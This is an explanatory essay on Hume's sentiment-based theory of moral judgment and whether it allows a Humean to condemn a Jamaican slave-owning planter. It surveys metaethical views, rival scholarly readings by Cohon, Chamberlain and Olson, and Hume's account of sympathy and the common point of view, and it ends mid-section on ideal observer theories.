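# Hume on moral judgment, and whether it leaves room to condemn slavery

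## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

David Hume (1711–1776), a Scottish philosopher and historian, set out his moral philosophy mainly in Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1740, and again in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He held that people tell right from wrong by feeling, and that they could not do so by reason alone. His word for a feeling was "sentiment", and a moral sentiment is the approval or disapproval that someone feels when considering a character or an action apart from their own interest.

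Slavery was legal in the British colonies throughout Hume's life. Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807 and legislated against colonial slavery in 1833. Before abolishing the trade, it had passed dozens of Acts to encourage, regulate and monitor it, according to the UK Parliament's *Trading with Africa*. Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, give an estimate of over 2.5 million enslaved people carried on British ships between 1701 and 1807. They also report the economic historian Barbara Solow's estimate that the profits of slaveholding were around 5 percent of Britain's GDP. Other historians think the plantations barely made a profit, but many people in Britain grew rich from them.

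Suppose a sugar planter in Jamaica in 1750 knows what the work does to the people he owns, has his facts right, and feels no disapproval. A Humean (someone who accepts Hume's account of morality) tells him that slavery is wrong. If her judgment rests on feeling, the planter can reply that he feels otherwise, and it is not obvious what more she can say against him.

A Humean cannot condemn a slave-owning planter simply by accusing him of bad reasoning. Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that if someone would sooner see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on the finger, this preference is not "contrary to reason". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains that he meant only that reason alone cannot distinguish between the two choices, though readers often take him to mean that nobody could have grounds for condemning such a preference. For Hume, those grounds come from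 feeling. The puzzle is how feeling can provide grounds for condemning the planter when he and the Humean feel differently.

The philosopher Catherine Wilson describes the same discomfort from the modern reader's side in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?* Most of her readers judge at once that slavery is wrong and was wrong in antiquity too. Yet they seem to lack a sound justification for thinking this judgment correct, as distinct from the sadness and offence they feel on reading about ancient slaves.

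### What "slavery is wrong" means on each view

In metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, philosophers disagree about whether the sentence "slavery is wrong" can be true or false. Cognitivists think it can, and that someone who says it is stating a belief, much like someone who says that slavery was legal in Jamaica. Non-cognitivists think the judgment is fundamentally an attitude, closer to a desire or a feeling of disapproval than to a belief, and that attitudes are neither true nor false.

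Expressivism is the modern form of non-cognitivism. Expressivists hold that saying "slavery is wrong" expresses an attitude against slavery, rather than describing a fact or reporting what the speaker feels. A. J. Ayer gave an early, blunt version in 1936. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, he thought that "Stealing money is wrong" does no more than "Stealing money!!" said in a special tone of disapproval. Later expressivists have wanted to keep much more of ordinary moral talk. Simon Blackburn's programme, which he named quasi-realism, aims to show that an expressivist may speak of moral truth and moral error.

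Subjectivism sounds similar to non-cognitivism, but it is a form of cognitivism. Subjectivists think that a moral statement describes the feelings of the speaker, or of some group or spectator, so that "slavery is wrong" means something like "I disapprove of slavery" or "my society disapproves of it". Such a statement is true or false, depending on what the people in question feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* illustrates the difference with two ways of conveying dislike, saying "I dislike this" and booing. Subjectivists think that moral statements work like "I dislike this", while many early non-cognitivists thought that they work like booing.

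Both views leave out something that many people take for granted, that the wrongness of slavery doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. A claim is objectively true, or "stance-independent", if it is true whatever anyone thinks or feels about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a diamond, which would be made of carbon even if everyone believed otherwise, but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that. The wrongness of slavery surely depends on minds in some way, since it depends on what enslaved people suffer, and suffering is a state of mind. The dispute is about whether it also depends on the attitudes of whoever is judging.

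A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are objectively true. On this view, "slavery is wrong" is true whatever the speaker feels and whatever norms prevail around him. An error theorist agrees that the speaker is trying to state an objective truth, but thinks he fails because there are no objective moral truths. J. L. Mackie defended this theory by arguing that wrongness would have to be a property quite unlike any we can detect by ordinary means, and that we have no good reason to think it exists. An error theorist treats "slavery is wrong" roughly as an atheist treats "God loves you". She must say the same of "slavery is right", so her theory does not justify slavery either.

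A relativist thinks that a moral claim is true or justified only relative to a society's or a person's standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* gives the example that "slavery is unjust" is true relative to the moral framework of most Norwegians today, and false relative to that of most white South Carolinians in the eighteenth century. Relativists compare this with two people in different towns who can both be right when one says that it is raining and the other says that it is not. Relativism can be combined with realism, though people tend to treat them as opposites. Someone might believe that different castes have different duties, and that this is simply how the universe is.

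Hume's theory is a form of sentimentalism, the view that moral judgments or moral distinctions depend on human feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) separates four things "depend" can mean here. Feelings may explain why people make the moral judgments they do. The judgments may consist of feelings, or be about them. Moral facts may have to do with how people respond. Or feelings may justify moral judgments. These claims are logically independent, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

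Sentimentalism does not entail non-cognitivism. Only some accounts of what a moral judgment consists of conflict with the idea that it can be true or false. A sentimentalist can hold that disapproval leads people to believe that slavery is wrong, and that this belief is true. Similarly, "Rotten food is disgusting" is true even though it depends on human reactions.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid attacked the view that moral approval is only a feeling. Golub (2019), in *Reid on Moral Sentimentalism*, argues that Reid confused non-cognitivism about moral thought with subjectivism about moral properties. Scholars still disagree about which view, if either, Hume held. Many present-day philosophers who see him as a forerunner are non-cognitivists. Rachel Cohon reads him as a cognitivist, for whom moral judgments are beliefs about which character traits please or pain human spectators. Jonas Olson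 also argues against the non-cognitivist reading in *Hume's sentimentalism* (2021). In *Expressivism, motivation internalism, and Hume*, Richard Joyce argues that well-chosen quotations can make Hume an expressivist, a subjectivist, a sceptic or even a utilitarian, and that his position may be indeterminate in modern terms. So when we ask whether Hume's account leaves room to condemn slavery, an objection that defeats expressivism may not apply to his view, and vice versa.

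### What a critic may want

A Humean who condemns slavery does not contradict herself, because she disapproves of slavery and thinks moral judgment rests on disapproval. But a Humean who approves of slavery is equally consistent, and so is one who condemns it only when the victims are her own relatives. Logical consistency is therefore too easy to achieve to satisfy critics who ask whether a Humean can coherently condemn slavery.

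An answer should not be expected to convert a slave-owning planter, since no theory of ethics can promise that. A critic of slavery can prove her case to anyone who grants that all races are equally human and that all human beings have the same basic rights. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who denies those premises can reject the proof "without being inconsistent or irrational". Realists are no better placed. If moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, everyone could be mistaken about them. Wilson asks the realist how "we" can be sure of knowing that slavery is wrong, when reflective people with the same basic emotions as ours once thought it acceptable.

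A critic may reasonably want at least six things from a condemnation of slavery, ranging between mere consistency and a proof that would move the planter.

1. It counts the suffering of the enslaved, whoever is judging. An investor in London who profits from a plantation and has never seen one should reach the same verdict as a person who has worked on it. Feelings do not obviously behave like this. Hume himself noticed that people share most readily in the feelings of those who are close to them or like them.

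2. It treats slavery as a violation of right, and not only as unkindness. Some ancient slaves were musicians, tutors or scribes, and Wilson doubts that all of them had terrible lives. Greek and Roman law still let their owners sell them, beat them or kill them. The critic wants to say that an owner wrongs even the slave whom he treats well.

3. It finds societies that approved of slavery mistaken. To call them different is not enough. Wilson imagines an anti-realist for whom the gap between our views and a slaveholding people's is like the gap between our clothes and our great-great-grandmothers', and this is what the critic cannot accept. Some defenders of slavery had their facts wrong, such as the Americans who claimed that black people were less than human. A society that had its facts right and approved anyway is the harder case.

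4. People can deny it, argue for it and reason from it. "If slavery is wrong, then so is insuring slave ships" makes sense even to someone who has not made up his mind about slavery. Ayer's exclamation does not fit into that sentence, since nobody can put a shout after "if". This is a difficulty for non-cognitivists in particular, and a sentimentalist who is a cognitivist does not face it.

5. It would hold even if everyone felt differently. Diamonds would be worth nothing if nobody wanted them. The critic wants slavery to be unlike diamonds in this respect, so that if the whole world came to approve of it, it would be as wrong as before. That sounds like realism under another name, although quasi-realists deny that one has to be a realist to say it.

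6. Someone who doubts that it is objectively true can sincerely hold it. Bertrand Russell is a well-known case of the strain this can cause. For most of his life he thought that ethical statements express desires and state nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* quotes his admission that he could not refute the arguments for this kind of view, and could not believe either that his own dislike was all that was wrong with wanton cruelty.

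A theory can meet some of these demands and fail others, and even a theory that treats right and wrong as objective may not meet them all. Aristotle is usually counted as a realist, but he thought slavery was natural because the universe itself was a hierarchy. His standard did not depend on anyone's feelings, and it implied that the slaveholders of his day were doing nothing wrong.

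## What did Hume think a moral judgment is?

Hume thought the mind contains only perceptions, which are either impressions or ideas. Impressions are sensations and feelings, and ideas are the fainter copies of impressions that we use in thinking. Seeing something red gives us an impression, and picturing it afterwards in the dark gives us an idea. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book 3 of the *Treatise*, Hume asked which of the two we use to tell virtue from vice.

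Hume's opponents were rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, who thought that we discover right and wrong by reasoning. They held that the "immutable measures of right and wrong" are the same for every rational being, and bind God as well as us. A rationalist can tell a slave-owning planter that he has made an error of reasoning, but Hume argued that the planter has made no such error.

### Why reason alone is not enough

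Hume's best-known argument, which philosophers call the motivation argument, starts from the fact that moral opinions affect what people do. People are often "deter'd from some actions by the opinion of injustice", and if they were not, nobody would have any reason to teach moral rules. Hume also holds that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. He concludes that moral opinions cannot come from reason alone.

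Hume relied on Book 2 of the *Treatise* for the claim that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. He thought we use reason only to compare ideas, as when a merchant adds up his accounts, and to work out matters of fact, especially causes and effects. The merchant's arithmetic affects what he does only because he wants to settle a debt or collect one. Likewise, knowing that one thing causes another doesn't move us if we are indifferent to both. Suppose a woman in London works out that her sugar comes from a plantation where overseers work people to death. She will stop buying it only if she cares about those deaths, which Hume thought takes feeling as well as reasoning.

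His other main argument is about what reason can assess. Rachel Cohon, a Hume scholar, calls it the "Representation Argument" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. Reason discovers truth and falsehood. Only something that represents the world, such as a belief that a ship has sailed, can be true or false, because only a representation can match the world or fail to. Passions, choices and actions don't represent anything. Hume called them "original facts and realities, compleat in themselves". An action therefore cannot agree or conflict with reason. But an action can deserve praise or blame, so being blameworthy cannot be the same as being unreasonable.

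Hume rejected one possible rationalist reply, that actions are wrong when they rest on false beliefs. He answered that such mistakes are "commonly very innocent". A man who reaches for a fruit because he wrongly thinks it will taste good has done nothing wicked. If falsehood were the source of vice, all vices would be equally bad, since one false belief cannot be more false than another, and it wouldn't matter whether the mistake was about an apple or a kingdom. Vice also cannot begin with a mistaken belief about right and wrong, because right and wrong must already exist for someone to be mistaken about them.

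The planter of 1750 has his facts right, and Hume discussed a similar case in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to the second *Enquiry*. He compared Oedipus, who killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, with Nero, who had his mother Agrippina killed and knew who she was. When we detest Nero, we feel sentiments "against which he was hardened"; we have not noticed a relation between them that he missed. Hume still called this a mistake "of right", and said that such mistakes are usually criminal while mistakes of fact are not. He would presumably have said that the planter, too, lacks a feeling rather than information.

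Hume also tried to show that wrongness cannot be a relation of the kind we find in mathematics. A sapling that grows up and destroys its parent tree stands in the same relation to that tree as a murderous child does to a parent, and nobody blames the sapling. One objection is that the child chose to kill. Hume replied that the choice only causes the action and doesn't change the relation between killer and killed. This is probably his least convincing reply, since a rationalist can count the choice among the things reason examines. His argument was stronger when he asked his opponents to name the relation they had in mind. If they said that a crime is an action contrary to the rule of right, he asked what determines that rule. If they said that reason determines it by examining the moral relations of actions, their argument was circular.

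### Looking for the vice

Hume then turned from relations to matters of fact. He asked his reader to examine a wilful murder and find the fact that we call vice. The reader will find only passions, motives, choices and thoughts. "The vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object", Hume wrote. You find it only when you look inward and notice "a sentiment of disapprobation, which arises in you, towards this action". Similarly, the log of a slave ship could record every death, every punishment and the captain's reasons for each decision, but on Hume's view no entry would record the wrongness of the voyage.

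A moral realist can object that Hume expected the vice to be an extra fact alongside the motives and the death, when it may simply consist in them. The second *Enquiry* begins to answer this. Hume observed there that ill-will is not always a crime, and that ingratitude is one only because the ungrateful person has received kindness. He concluded that the crime arises from a combination of circumstances that leads a spectator to feel blame, and is not "any particular individual fact". This doesn't quite meet the objection, because wrongness might be a pattern of facts instead of a single one. But the realist then has to explain what makes one pattern criminal and another innocent, and Hume thought nobody could do so without turning to feeling.

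Hume compared vice and virtue to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which the philosophers and scientists of his time regarded as "not qualities in objects, but perceptions in the mind". He did not think that this made morality any less serious. He wrote that this discovery about morals, like the one in physics, has "little or no influence on practice", and that nothing can be "more real, or concern us more" than our own feelings of pleasure and uneasiness. He repeated the comparison in a note to his essay "The Sceptic", where he wrote that this view takes nothing away from the reality of virtue and vice.

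The section ends with a much-disputed paragraph. Hume observed that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case, then suddenly put an "ought" in every sentence. He found it "altogether inconceivable" how an "ought" could be deduced from such different statements. An example of such an inference is "The slave trade kills thousands of Africans every year, so Parliament ought to abolish it."

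According to the dominant twentieth-century interpretation, Hume meant that no moral conclusion follows logically from purely factual premises. R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, called this "Hume's Law". Some readers have gone further and taken the paragraph to imply non-cognitivism, the view that "ought" sentences express attitudes and state nothing, which would explain why no statement of fact entails them. Olson's *Humes sentimentalism* (2018, in Swedish) offers a simpler explanation. With some technical exceptions, the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that wasn't already in the premises. We cannot derive a conclusion about sugar from premises that don't mention sugar, yet nobody thinks that sentences about sugar are neither true nor false.

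Readers who think that Hume was a cognitivist take the paragraph to be about how we first come to know virtue and vice. On their reading, we could never have got these ideas from reasoning alone, without ever feeling approval or disapproval, but someone who already has them can infer that a particular overseer is vicious from a report of what he does. Supporters of this reading point out that Hume often made such inferences himself, as Cohon's Stanford Encyclopedia article mentions. Olson adds, following the Hume scholar Annette Baier, that "deduce" had a wider meaning in Hume's day and could cover any inference, including a merely probable one.

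In the second *Enquiry* Hume gave reason a larger part. We praise many qualities because they are useful, and only reason can tell us what is useful, so reason "must enter for a considerable share" in moral decisions, particularly in questions of justice. To settle a dispute over whether the colonies would prosper without slavery, for example, we would rely mostly on reason. But Hume thought we would be indifferent to the answer without "a feeling for the happiness of mankind, and a resentment of their misery".

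On this account, feeling adds something that reason could not have discovered. Euclid explained every property of the circle without mentioning its beauty, because the beauty is an effect that the circle has on the mind. Hume called our capacity for such feelings taste. Reason shows us objects as they are, while taste changes how they appear to us, "gilding or staining all natural objects with the colours, borrowed from internal sentiment", and so "raises, in a manner, a new creation".

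In *Hume*, a chapter in a 2023 book on the major moral philosophers, Millican takes this to mean that morality is not part of the world that reason describes, although our judgments make it seem to be. He calls this anti-realism "constructive" because Hume was not trying to debunk morality and thoroughly approved of the new creation. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume ranked those who deny "the reality of moral distinctions" among the "disingenuous disputants", who don't believe what they say.

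### Where the motivation argument goes wrong

Many modern philosophers take the motivation argument further than Hume did. Eggers (2015), in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, reports that it is widely considered the most powerful argument for non-cognitivism. In its modern form, moral judgments by themselves move people to act, beliefs by themselves cannot, and so moral judgments are not beliefs. Hume concluded that the rules of morality "are not conclusions of our reason". The modern conclusion is considerably stronger than Hume's, and it is not obvious that his premises support even his own.

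Pigden argues in *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?* that the premises must mean that moral opinions not only affect what people do but can give someone a new desire without the help of any desire the person already has. Hume's evidence does not show this. Warnings on cigarette packets deter some smokers, but only because smokers do not want to die. Moral opinions may work in the same way. The woman who gives up sugar because she thinks slavery is wrong may already want to avoid taking part in wrongdoing. As Pigden notes, we teach children to want to do right as well as telling them what is right.

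The premise about reason must be strong too. If a conclusion of reason could produce a desire, and that desire then produced an action, reason would move people indirectly, and moral opinions might move them in the same way. To exclude this possibility, Hume must claim that conclusions of reason can never produce new desires, except for the means to something a person already wants. But a rationalist who thinks that reason discovers our duties, and that discovering a duty can make us want to do it, would deny this. Pigden concludes that the argument begs the question, both as a case for non-cognitivism and as a case for Hume's own view.

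Hume seems to have thought that some beliefs can produce desires. He wrote in Book 1 of the *Treatise* that believing in a future pleasure or pain affects us much as feeling it does, only less strongly. Believing that a tooth extraction will hurt, for example, makes me dread it. On Olson's reading, Hume did not think a separate desire had to be there first. Millican agrees that beliefs can motivate for Hume. He suggests that the representation argument, which seems to make reason wholly inert, merely separates the job of reason from that of the will. He thinks it is probably no coincidence that Hume left that argument out when he rewrote Books 2 and 3.

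Even if both premises are true, non-cognitivism doesn't follow. Hume wrote only that people are "often" governed by their duties, so some moral opinions may be ordinary beliefs that don't move anyone to act. Pigden repairs the argument by turning it into an inference to the best explanation: moral opinions often move people to act, which beliefs never do, so moral opinions are probably not beliefs.

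The other problem is harder to repair. Even if a moral judgment does not come from reason alone, it may still be a belief, because Hume did not think that all beliefs come from reason. My belief that I am hungry comes from a sensation. Cohon adds beliefs that we get directly from the senses or from sympathy, Hume's name for the mechanism that passes other people's feelings on to us. Some beliefs may need both reasoning and feeling. I can infer that the next bottle of a wine will be pleasant only if I have enjoyed wine before. "Slavery is wrong" might be a belief of this sort, one that someone who had never disapproved of anything could not reach by reasoning.

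Cohon describes a way to rescue the original argument. If "reason" means the activity of comparing ideas, and "morals" means the activity of telling good from bad, Hume was arguing only that these are different activities. His example of looking for the vice in a murder independently supports this conclusion, but the conclusion leaves open what a moral judgment is once we have made one.

### Four readings

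On every reading, Hume holds that we primarily judge people's characters, and judge their actions only as signs of character. "Slavery is wrong" is a judgment about an institution, so a Humean has to connect it with the cruelty and greed of those who enslave others, or with the virtue of justice, which raises its own problems. Cohon's encyclopedia article sorts the main interpretations into four, and each gives "Slavery is wrong" a different meaning.

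Antony Flew, Simon Blackburn, Francis Snare and John Bricke think that for Hume a moral judgment either is a feeling or expresses one. This is the non-cognitivist reading, which many first-time readers of Hume find the natural one. He wrote that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of", and that when we admire a character "the very feeling constitutes our praise". In the second *Enquiry* he called blame "an active feeling or sentiment", as opposed to a "speculative proposition or affirmation". If feelings cannot be true or false, as the representation argument implies, then moral judgments can't be either. "Slavery is wrong" would be an expression of disapproval. The Humean would be against slavery and the planter wouldn't, but neither would have said anything false. Some defenders of this reading allow that a moral judgment also has some factual content, but insist that the attitude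 is what makes it a moral judgment.

The descriptive reading makes Hume a subjectivist. Its best evidence is his comment, straight after the murder example, that in calling an action vicious "you mean nothing, but that" you have a feeling of blame when you contemplate it. On the simplest version, the feelings are the speaker's own. "Slavery is wrong" is then true when the Humean says it, but the planter who says that slavery is not wrong is also telling the truth about his feelings, so the two don't disagree. This version is also hard to reconcile with Hume's remark that "we do not infer a character to be virtuous, because it pleases." He seems to have thought that in feeling a certain kind of pleasure we already feel that the character is virtuous, without first observing ourselves.

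On a more careful version, a moral judgment describes what a spectator would feel from the common point of view, the shared standpoint we take when we set our own position aside. The planter's claim is then false if such a spectator would disapprove, whatever the planter feels.

On the dispositional reading, one of J. L. Mackie's proposals, a moral judgment is a claim about the thing judged. To call a trait vicious is to say that it tends to cause disapproval in a suitable spectator. Pigden also attributes a view of this kind to Hume, and it fits Hume's comparison with colours and his definition of virtue in the second *Enquiry* as whatever "gives to a spectator the pleasing sentiment of approbation". Just as sugar is soluble even while it is dry, slavery could be wrong where nobody disapproved of it, if it would arouse disapproval in anyone who considered it from the right standpoint. The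 judgment that slavery is wrong is therefore true or false depending on facts about slavery and human nature.

The interpreters in Cohon's last group distinguish two things that we might call a moral judgment: a feeling of disapproval, which is neither true nor false, and a belief, which can be true or false. They disagree about the content of the belief. Nicholas Capaldi takes it to be a factual belief about moral sentiments. Cohon thinks that we form it by copying the feeling. When I see a red letter box, I have an impression of red, and I keep an idea of red that I can attach to the box when it's out of sight. Likewise, someone who has felt disapproval of cruelty keeps an idea copied from that feeling, and the idea represents cruelty as having the quality she experienced. So a tired reader on her hundredth account of a slave voyage might feel nothing and still believe that what she is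 reading about was wrong.

If the belief that slavery is wrong represents wrongness as a quality in slavery itself, it seems false on Hume's view, since he located vice in the mind of the person who disapproves. That would make him an error theorist. But the comparison with colours suggests that the belief could be true. Hume thought that redness was a perception in the mind, yet we ordinarily count it as true that blood is red, because blood looks red to people with normal sight in good light. "Slavery is wrong" could be true in the same way, if slavery arouses disapproval in people who consider it properly.

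### Chamberlain against Olson

Because the motivation argument gives so little support to the non-cognitivist reading, the most recent defender of that reading, Chamberlain, draws his evidence from Hume's general theory of the mind instead. In *Hume's emotivist theory of moral judgements* (2020), he argues that Hume was an emotivist, meaning that Hume thought moral judgments express emotions and do nothing else. The argument has two steps.

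The first, which he calls the Causal Thesis, is that whenever we perceive or even think about a harmful or disagreeable trait, we immediately disapprove, and whenever we think about a useful or agreeable one, we approve. Colours are different. Thinking about a red letter box does not make me see red, so I need beliefs about the colours of things I can't see. But thinking about an overseer's cruelty makes me disapprove, so I never have to judge it without the feeling. The philosopher Don Garrett had objected that someone could learn from the *New York Times* that Mother Teresa is virtuous, and so believe it without feeling anything. Chamberlain replies that the reader will take her to have useful or agreeable traits, and that this thought will cause approval.

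The second step, the Vivacity Thesis, rules out a belief existing alongside the feeling. For Hume, an idea differs from the impression it copies only in being less vivid, and a belief is a lively idea. Chamberlain argues that we can't have an impression and an otherwise identical belief at the same time, because we are certain of our impressions, whereas our beliefs always leave some room for doubt. When I look at a red box, I can't merely believe that it looks red to me. Chamberlain thinks the belief that cruelty is a vice could only be the lively idea of cruelty causing my disapproval. But thinking about cruelty causes the disapproval itself, so I can never have the belief instead.

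On this view I can believe the planter approves of slavery, and imagine approving of it myself, but I cannot believe that slavery is wrong; I can only disapprove of it. Chamberlain concedes that readers today may find this part of the theory "counterintuitive, perhaps startlingly so". He also admits that Hume never states the Vivacity Thesis, and that it is unclear how Hume would have understood some complex sentences with moral words, a difficulty that modern expressivists also face.

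The Causal Thesis is probably the weaker step. Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that experience teaches us to correct our feelings, or at least our language when the feelings are too stubborn to change. In the second *Enquiry* he allowed that "the heart takes not part entirely" with the general standards we use in conversation. Both remarks suggest that people sometimes call a distant person vicious without feeling much against him. If so, the judgment seems to be something other than the feeling. Chamberlain can reply that a calm moral feeling is still there, and that stronger and more partial feelings merely work against it. Hume did think that almost every idea brings some emotion with it, even ideas of number. But the reply relies heavily on that one generalisation, and Chamberlain himself grants that some people may be able to think about a vice and feel nothing.

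In *Hume's sentimentalism*, Jonas Olson objects that those who read Hume as a non-cognitivist conflate two views. Psychological non-cognitivism holds that a person who thinks slavery is wrong has an attitude, not a belief. Semantic non-cognitivism holds that the sentence "slavery is wrong" states nothing true or false. A philosopher can accept one and reject the other. In his Swedish article, Olson describes someone who thinks that a moral opinion consists in disapproval, but that a person who voices it is reporting her disapproval. On this account, her opinion is neither true nor false, but her statement is either true or false.

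Olson thinks that the usual evidence bears at most on the psychological question, since Hume and his contemporaries wrote very little about the meaning of moral words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes the classical sentimentalists as mainly asking a psychological question, namely which feature of human nature explains why we approve and blame. This is a good reason to be wary of quoting "you mean nothing, but that" as if it were a definition.

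Olson also rejects the psychological version. He argues that Hume never denied that there are moral facts, only that the understanding could discover them by itself. The disapproval we find in the murder example is, in Hume's words, "a matter of fact; but 'tis the object of feeling, not of reason". Olson suggests that the belief that a spectator who took up the common point of view would disapprove would suit this theory. I would need to have felt that disapproval myself to learn which traits provoke it, but I could then reason that similar traits will have similar effects on similar spectators. In his 2021 paper, Olson concludes that Hume appears to accept both moral beliefs and moral knowledge.

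Some passages in the second *Enquiry* favour him. Hume asked there whether we get "the knowledge" of moral distinctions by argument or by "an immediate feeling and finer internal sense", which treats feeling as a possible way of knowing something. He also described people changing their moral views after discovering a mistake. Giving money to beggars seems good, he thought, until we notice that it encourages idleness, and the ancients praised the killing of tyrants until they learned from experience that it made princes more cruel. In such cases we "adjust anew the boundaries of moral good and evil". Hume wrote as though people had found out something about right and wrong, although an emotivist can say that only their factual beliefs were false and that their feelings changed along with them.

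Olson is more convincing than Chamberlain about moral language, but Chamberlain's case doesn't depend on that point. Chamberlain is most persuasive about what goes on in someone's mind when she contemplates cruelty, where Hume's talk of feeling is hard to explain away. In his doctoral thesis, *Hume's moral sentiments and Humean moral aliefs* (2021), he went on to develop an "emotive subjectivist" theory of moral language, which he thinks fits several core features of Blackburn's quasi-realism. Hume may not have had a settled view on a question that philosophers had yet to formulate, as Richard Joyce suspects.

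On the descriptive, dispositional and copied-belief readings alike, "slavery is wrong" can be true, and its truth depends on how some spectator feels or would feel. The choice between these readings therefore matters less to the dispute with the planter than it seems to. If the spectator is whoever is speaking, the planter's denial is as true as the Humean's accusation. The Humean can say that he is mistaken only if the truth of both their claims depends on the same spectator.

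## How can feelings support a judgment that strangers share?

Hume's explanation of how people come to share a moral judgment begins with sympathy, which for him can pass many feelings between people, not only pity. Cheerful company makes us cheerful, and an angry face can spoil our mood. He thought sympathy was a more likely reason than climate for the similar temperament of people of the same nation.

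### How sympathy works

In *Of the love of fame*, a section of Book 2 of the *Treatise*, Hume described how we come to share another person's feeling. We cannot observe the feeling directly, so we infer it from signs such as tears or a raised voice. At first we have only an idea of the feeling, which we think of as someone else's. The idea then becomes more vivid until it turns into an impression, which means that we have the feeling ourselves.

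The extra vividness comes from our awareness of ourselves, which Hume thought was always extremely vivid. Some of it spreads to whatever we connect with ourselves. Since all human beings resemble each other, we can feel something of what anyone feels, but we do it more easily with people who share our country, language or manners. It also helps if they are nearby, or are our relatives or acquaintances. An English visitor to the planter in Jamaica would therefore find it easy to share his annoyance at a poor harvest, and much harder to share the feelings of a West African woman working in his fields. If the visitor relied on sympathy alone, he would take the planter's side.

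We can also infer a feeling from its cause. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, the section of Book 3 where he applied sympathy to morals, Hume imagined being present at a terrible surgical operation. He feels pity and terror before it begins, as the assistants lay out the bandages and heat the irons. In the same way, someone who learns how a plantation worked can sympathise with people who left no record of what they felt.

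When we think about a character trait and its usual effects on people, sympathy makes us share a little of the pleasure or pain it causes them, and so we morally approve or disapprove of the trait. Hume thought a trait could please us because it is useful or agreeable, either to the person who has it or to other people.

In the *Conclusion* of the second *Enquiry*, Hume illustrated all four grounds for praise with an imaginary young man, Cleanthes, whose new father-in-law is receiving congratulations. One friend praises Cleanthes for treating everyone fairly and kindly, which is useful to others. Another mentions his hard work at the law, which is useful to himself. A third has seen him enliven a party, and the last admires his calm through misfortunes. Hume thought that in ordinary life nobody praises a character on any other ground. Benefit to the person judging is not one of the four.

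### Correcting for distance

Hume himself raised an objection to his view that moral esteem comes from sympathy. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with our countrymen than with foreigners. Yet Hume thought we admire a good quality just as much in a distant country as in our own. If esteem came from sympathy, it seems that it should vary in the same way.

Hume replied that all feelings vary with distance, so every theory that bases morality on feeling has the same difficulty. A rationalist could accept this and reject all such theories, so Hume went on to explain how we deal with the variation. Each of us sees other people from a particular position, which keeps changing, as when a stranger becomes a friend. If we described people only as they appeared to us at the time, we would constantly contradict each other, and could not "converse together on any reasonable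 terms". We therefore judge from a common point of view, which anyone can take up. We judge beauty in a similar way. A beautiful face gives us less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't say that it has become less beautiful, because we know how it would look from nearer.

From this standpoint we cannot consult our own interests, because everyone's are different. Hume thought the only interests that look the same to every spectator are those of the person being judged and of the people connected with him. We consider how his character affects them, whether they are our friends or strangers, "countrymen or foreigners". Our sympathy with them is fainter than our concern for ourselves, but other spectators can share it, so Hume made it the standard of virtue.

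Sometimes we correct only our language, not our feelings. In Hume's example, a faithful servant may arouse more affection in us than Marcus Brutus, whom we know only from history, but we don't call the servant more admirable. We know that Brutus would have moved us more if we had known him equally well. Likewise, Hume thought that when we blame a crime in a history book as much as a recent one nearby, we mean that the old crime would make us just as indignant if it were equally close. Such a judgment looks much like a belief about what we would feel, which supports those who, like Olson, think that Hume had room for moral beliefs.

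In *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the “Common Point of View”*, Chamberlain argues instead that on Hume's theory moral feelings don't vary with distance in the first place, because they arise out of habit. He illustrates this with Hume's example of a man hanging high up in an iron cage, who can't help imagining a fall even though he knows that the iron will hold. Other feelings, such as affection, do vary with distance. On this reading, taking up the common point of view means expressing only our calm moral feelings in our verdict.

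Chamberlain concedes that Hume seems to contradict this in two places in the *Treatise*, and he claims only that his reading is right for the second *Enquiry*. But Hume also wrote there that our judgment "corrects the inequalities of our internal emotions", though Chamberlain can reply that these emotions are not the moral ones. Either way, someone who judges the planter from Edinburgh must not let her verdict depend on how close she feels to him. She either corrects her disapproval for distance or distinguishes it from her other feelings.

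In the second *Enquiry*, Hume connected the standpoint with the words we use. When a man calls someone his enemy or his rival, he speaks "the language of self-love" and expresses feelings peculiar to him. When he calls someone vicious or depraved, he "speaks another language" and expects everyone listening to agree, so he must choose a point of view he shares with them. Hume thought he could do this because everyone has some humanity, a concern for the good of others that responds to the same things in all of us. This concern need not be strong. In an earlier section, Hume asked whether anyone out walking would tread as willingly on the gouty toes of a man he had no quarrel with as on the pavement.

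The planter can call a slave who runs away his enemy. If he calls the slave wicked, he implies that people with no stake in the plantation would also disapprove, and those people would want to know why the slave ran away. Hume added that in our general judgments we don't blame someone for opposing us when his own interest is particularly concerned. He was allowing for ordinary selfishness, but a slave's interest in escaping is considerably stronger than most.

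The shared standpoint also makes it possible for the Humean and the planter to contradict each other. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, points out that when one person praises a character and another blames it, each speaking only from their own position, their feelings conflict but neither has denied what the other said. Once they use moral words according to a common standard, "he is vicious" and "he is not vicious" cannot both be right.

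### Why the spectator is not ideal

Several philosophers, including John Rawls and Roderick Firth, have taken Hume's spectator to be an ideal observer, someone who knows all the facts, has no biases and considers the effects on everyone. Firth defended an ideal observer theory in 1952, and thought any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God".

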